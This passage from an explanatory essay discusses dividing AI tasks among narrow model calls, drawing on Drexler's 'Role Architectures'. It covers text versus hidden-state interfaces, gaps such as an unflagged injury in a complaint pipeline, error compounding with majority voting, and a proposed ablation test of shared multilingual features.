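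Text can also serve as a common format for the whole system. If the first component translates every complaint into English, the fault classifier needs to understand only English. English is then a kind of hub outside the models, and each component can be narrow. The translator still has to handle several languages, and anything it leaves out is lost to all the later components.

Components could exchange hidden states instead of text. This is most practical between calls to the same model, because they use the same coordinates. Between different models, researchers would first have to fit a transformation from one space to the other, as Murphy and Brostow did. Hidden states are also much harder for people to check than sentences. *Role Architectures*, a 2023 essay by Eric Drexler, suggests a compromise in which components communicate through neural representations designed to be explainable.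 He presents this as a more ambitious alternative to natural language.

### Narrow roles for a general model

Drexler's case for dividing work doesn't depend on using small models. He argues that it is hard to make a language model behave well in response to every possible request, but much easier to make it useful and safe in a limited role with specified inputs and actions. Separate model calls would propose plans, evaluate them and carry them out step by step, while people make the choices. Each call would normally start without memory of earlier ones. The system can tolerate a model that sometimes makes serious mistakes if no single answer has high stakes and other calls check each answer.

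One general model can fill all of these roles, often with only a change of prompt. In Drexler's words, "Generality can facilitate specialization." Dividing the work is useful because people can follow and check each step, and because many problems have natural parts. These reasons hold whether or not the steps need a hub. The main argument for small models is their cost and speed, so a developer could begin with a general model in every role and replace it wherever a small model proves just as good.

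The main weakness of dividing a job is that the designer has to decide in advance what to check for. Suppose the customer also mentions that the kettle burned a child. The language detector returns "Spanish", the date component returns the date, and the classifier returns "overheating". The final component then writes an apology and offers a new kettle. Every component worked correctly, but the company missed the most important part of the message because no component was designed to check for injuries.

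A hub in each component would not prevent this. A general model that is asked only for a date will usually return only a date, even if its hidden states represent the injury. A better remedy is to add a component that reads the whole complaint and looks for anything the other steps don't cover. A broad shared representation is likely to be most useful in this component, because its inputs are varied and its task is open-ended. Drexler also suggests that general models could help design the division of work, which might uncover some missing questions before the system is in use.

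### Many small steps

Cutting a job into very small steps also gives errors more chances to occur. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right only 37% of the time. Repeating each step three times and taking the majority answer raises the accuracy of each step to about 99.97%, and that of the whole chain to 97%. Small steps make this easier because short answers are simple to compare.

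But repeated calls to the same model may not make independent errors. If there is a 0.1% chance at each step that all three calls misread the input in the same way, the whole chain can be right at most about 90% of the time, however reliable the calls are otherwise. A shared representation may make such errors more common. For example, if a model maps an Arabic word for "scorched" to the same place as the word for "dirty", every call that depends on the word may make the same mistake. Separate models with different training might disagree, which would at least reveal the problem. A shared representation therefore has a drawback in a divided system as well as a benefit, although none of the studies above measures the size of either.

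A direct test would use one multilingual model for all four steps of the complaints system. Researchers would remove the features that the model shares across languages, one step at a time, and measure the effect on that step and on the final reply. As a control, they would remove other features whose loss is equally harmful to the model. If the hub matters where inputs vary, removing the shared features should damage fault classification much more than language detection or the extraction of numerical dates, and the damage should be worst in languages with few examples. If the removal harmed all the steps about equally, or no more than the control did, the case that the hub plays a special role in divided systems would be weak.
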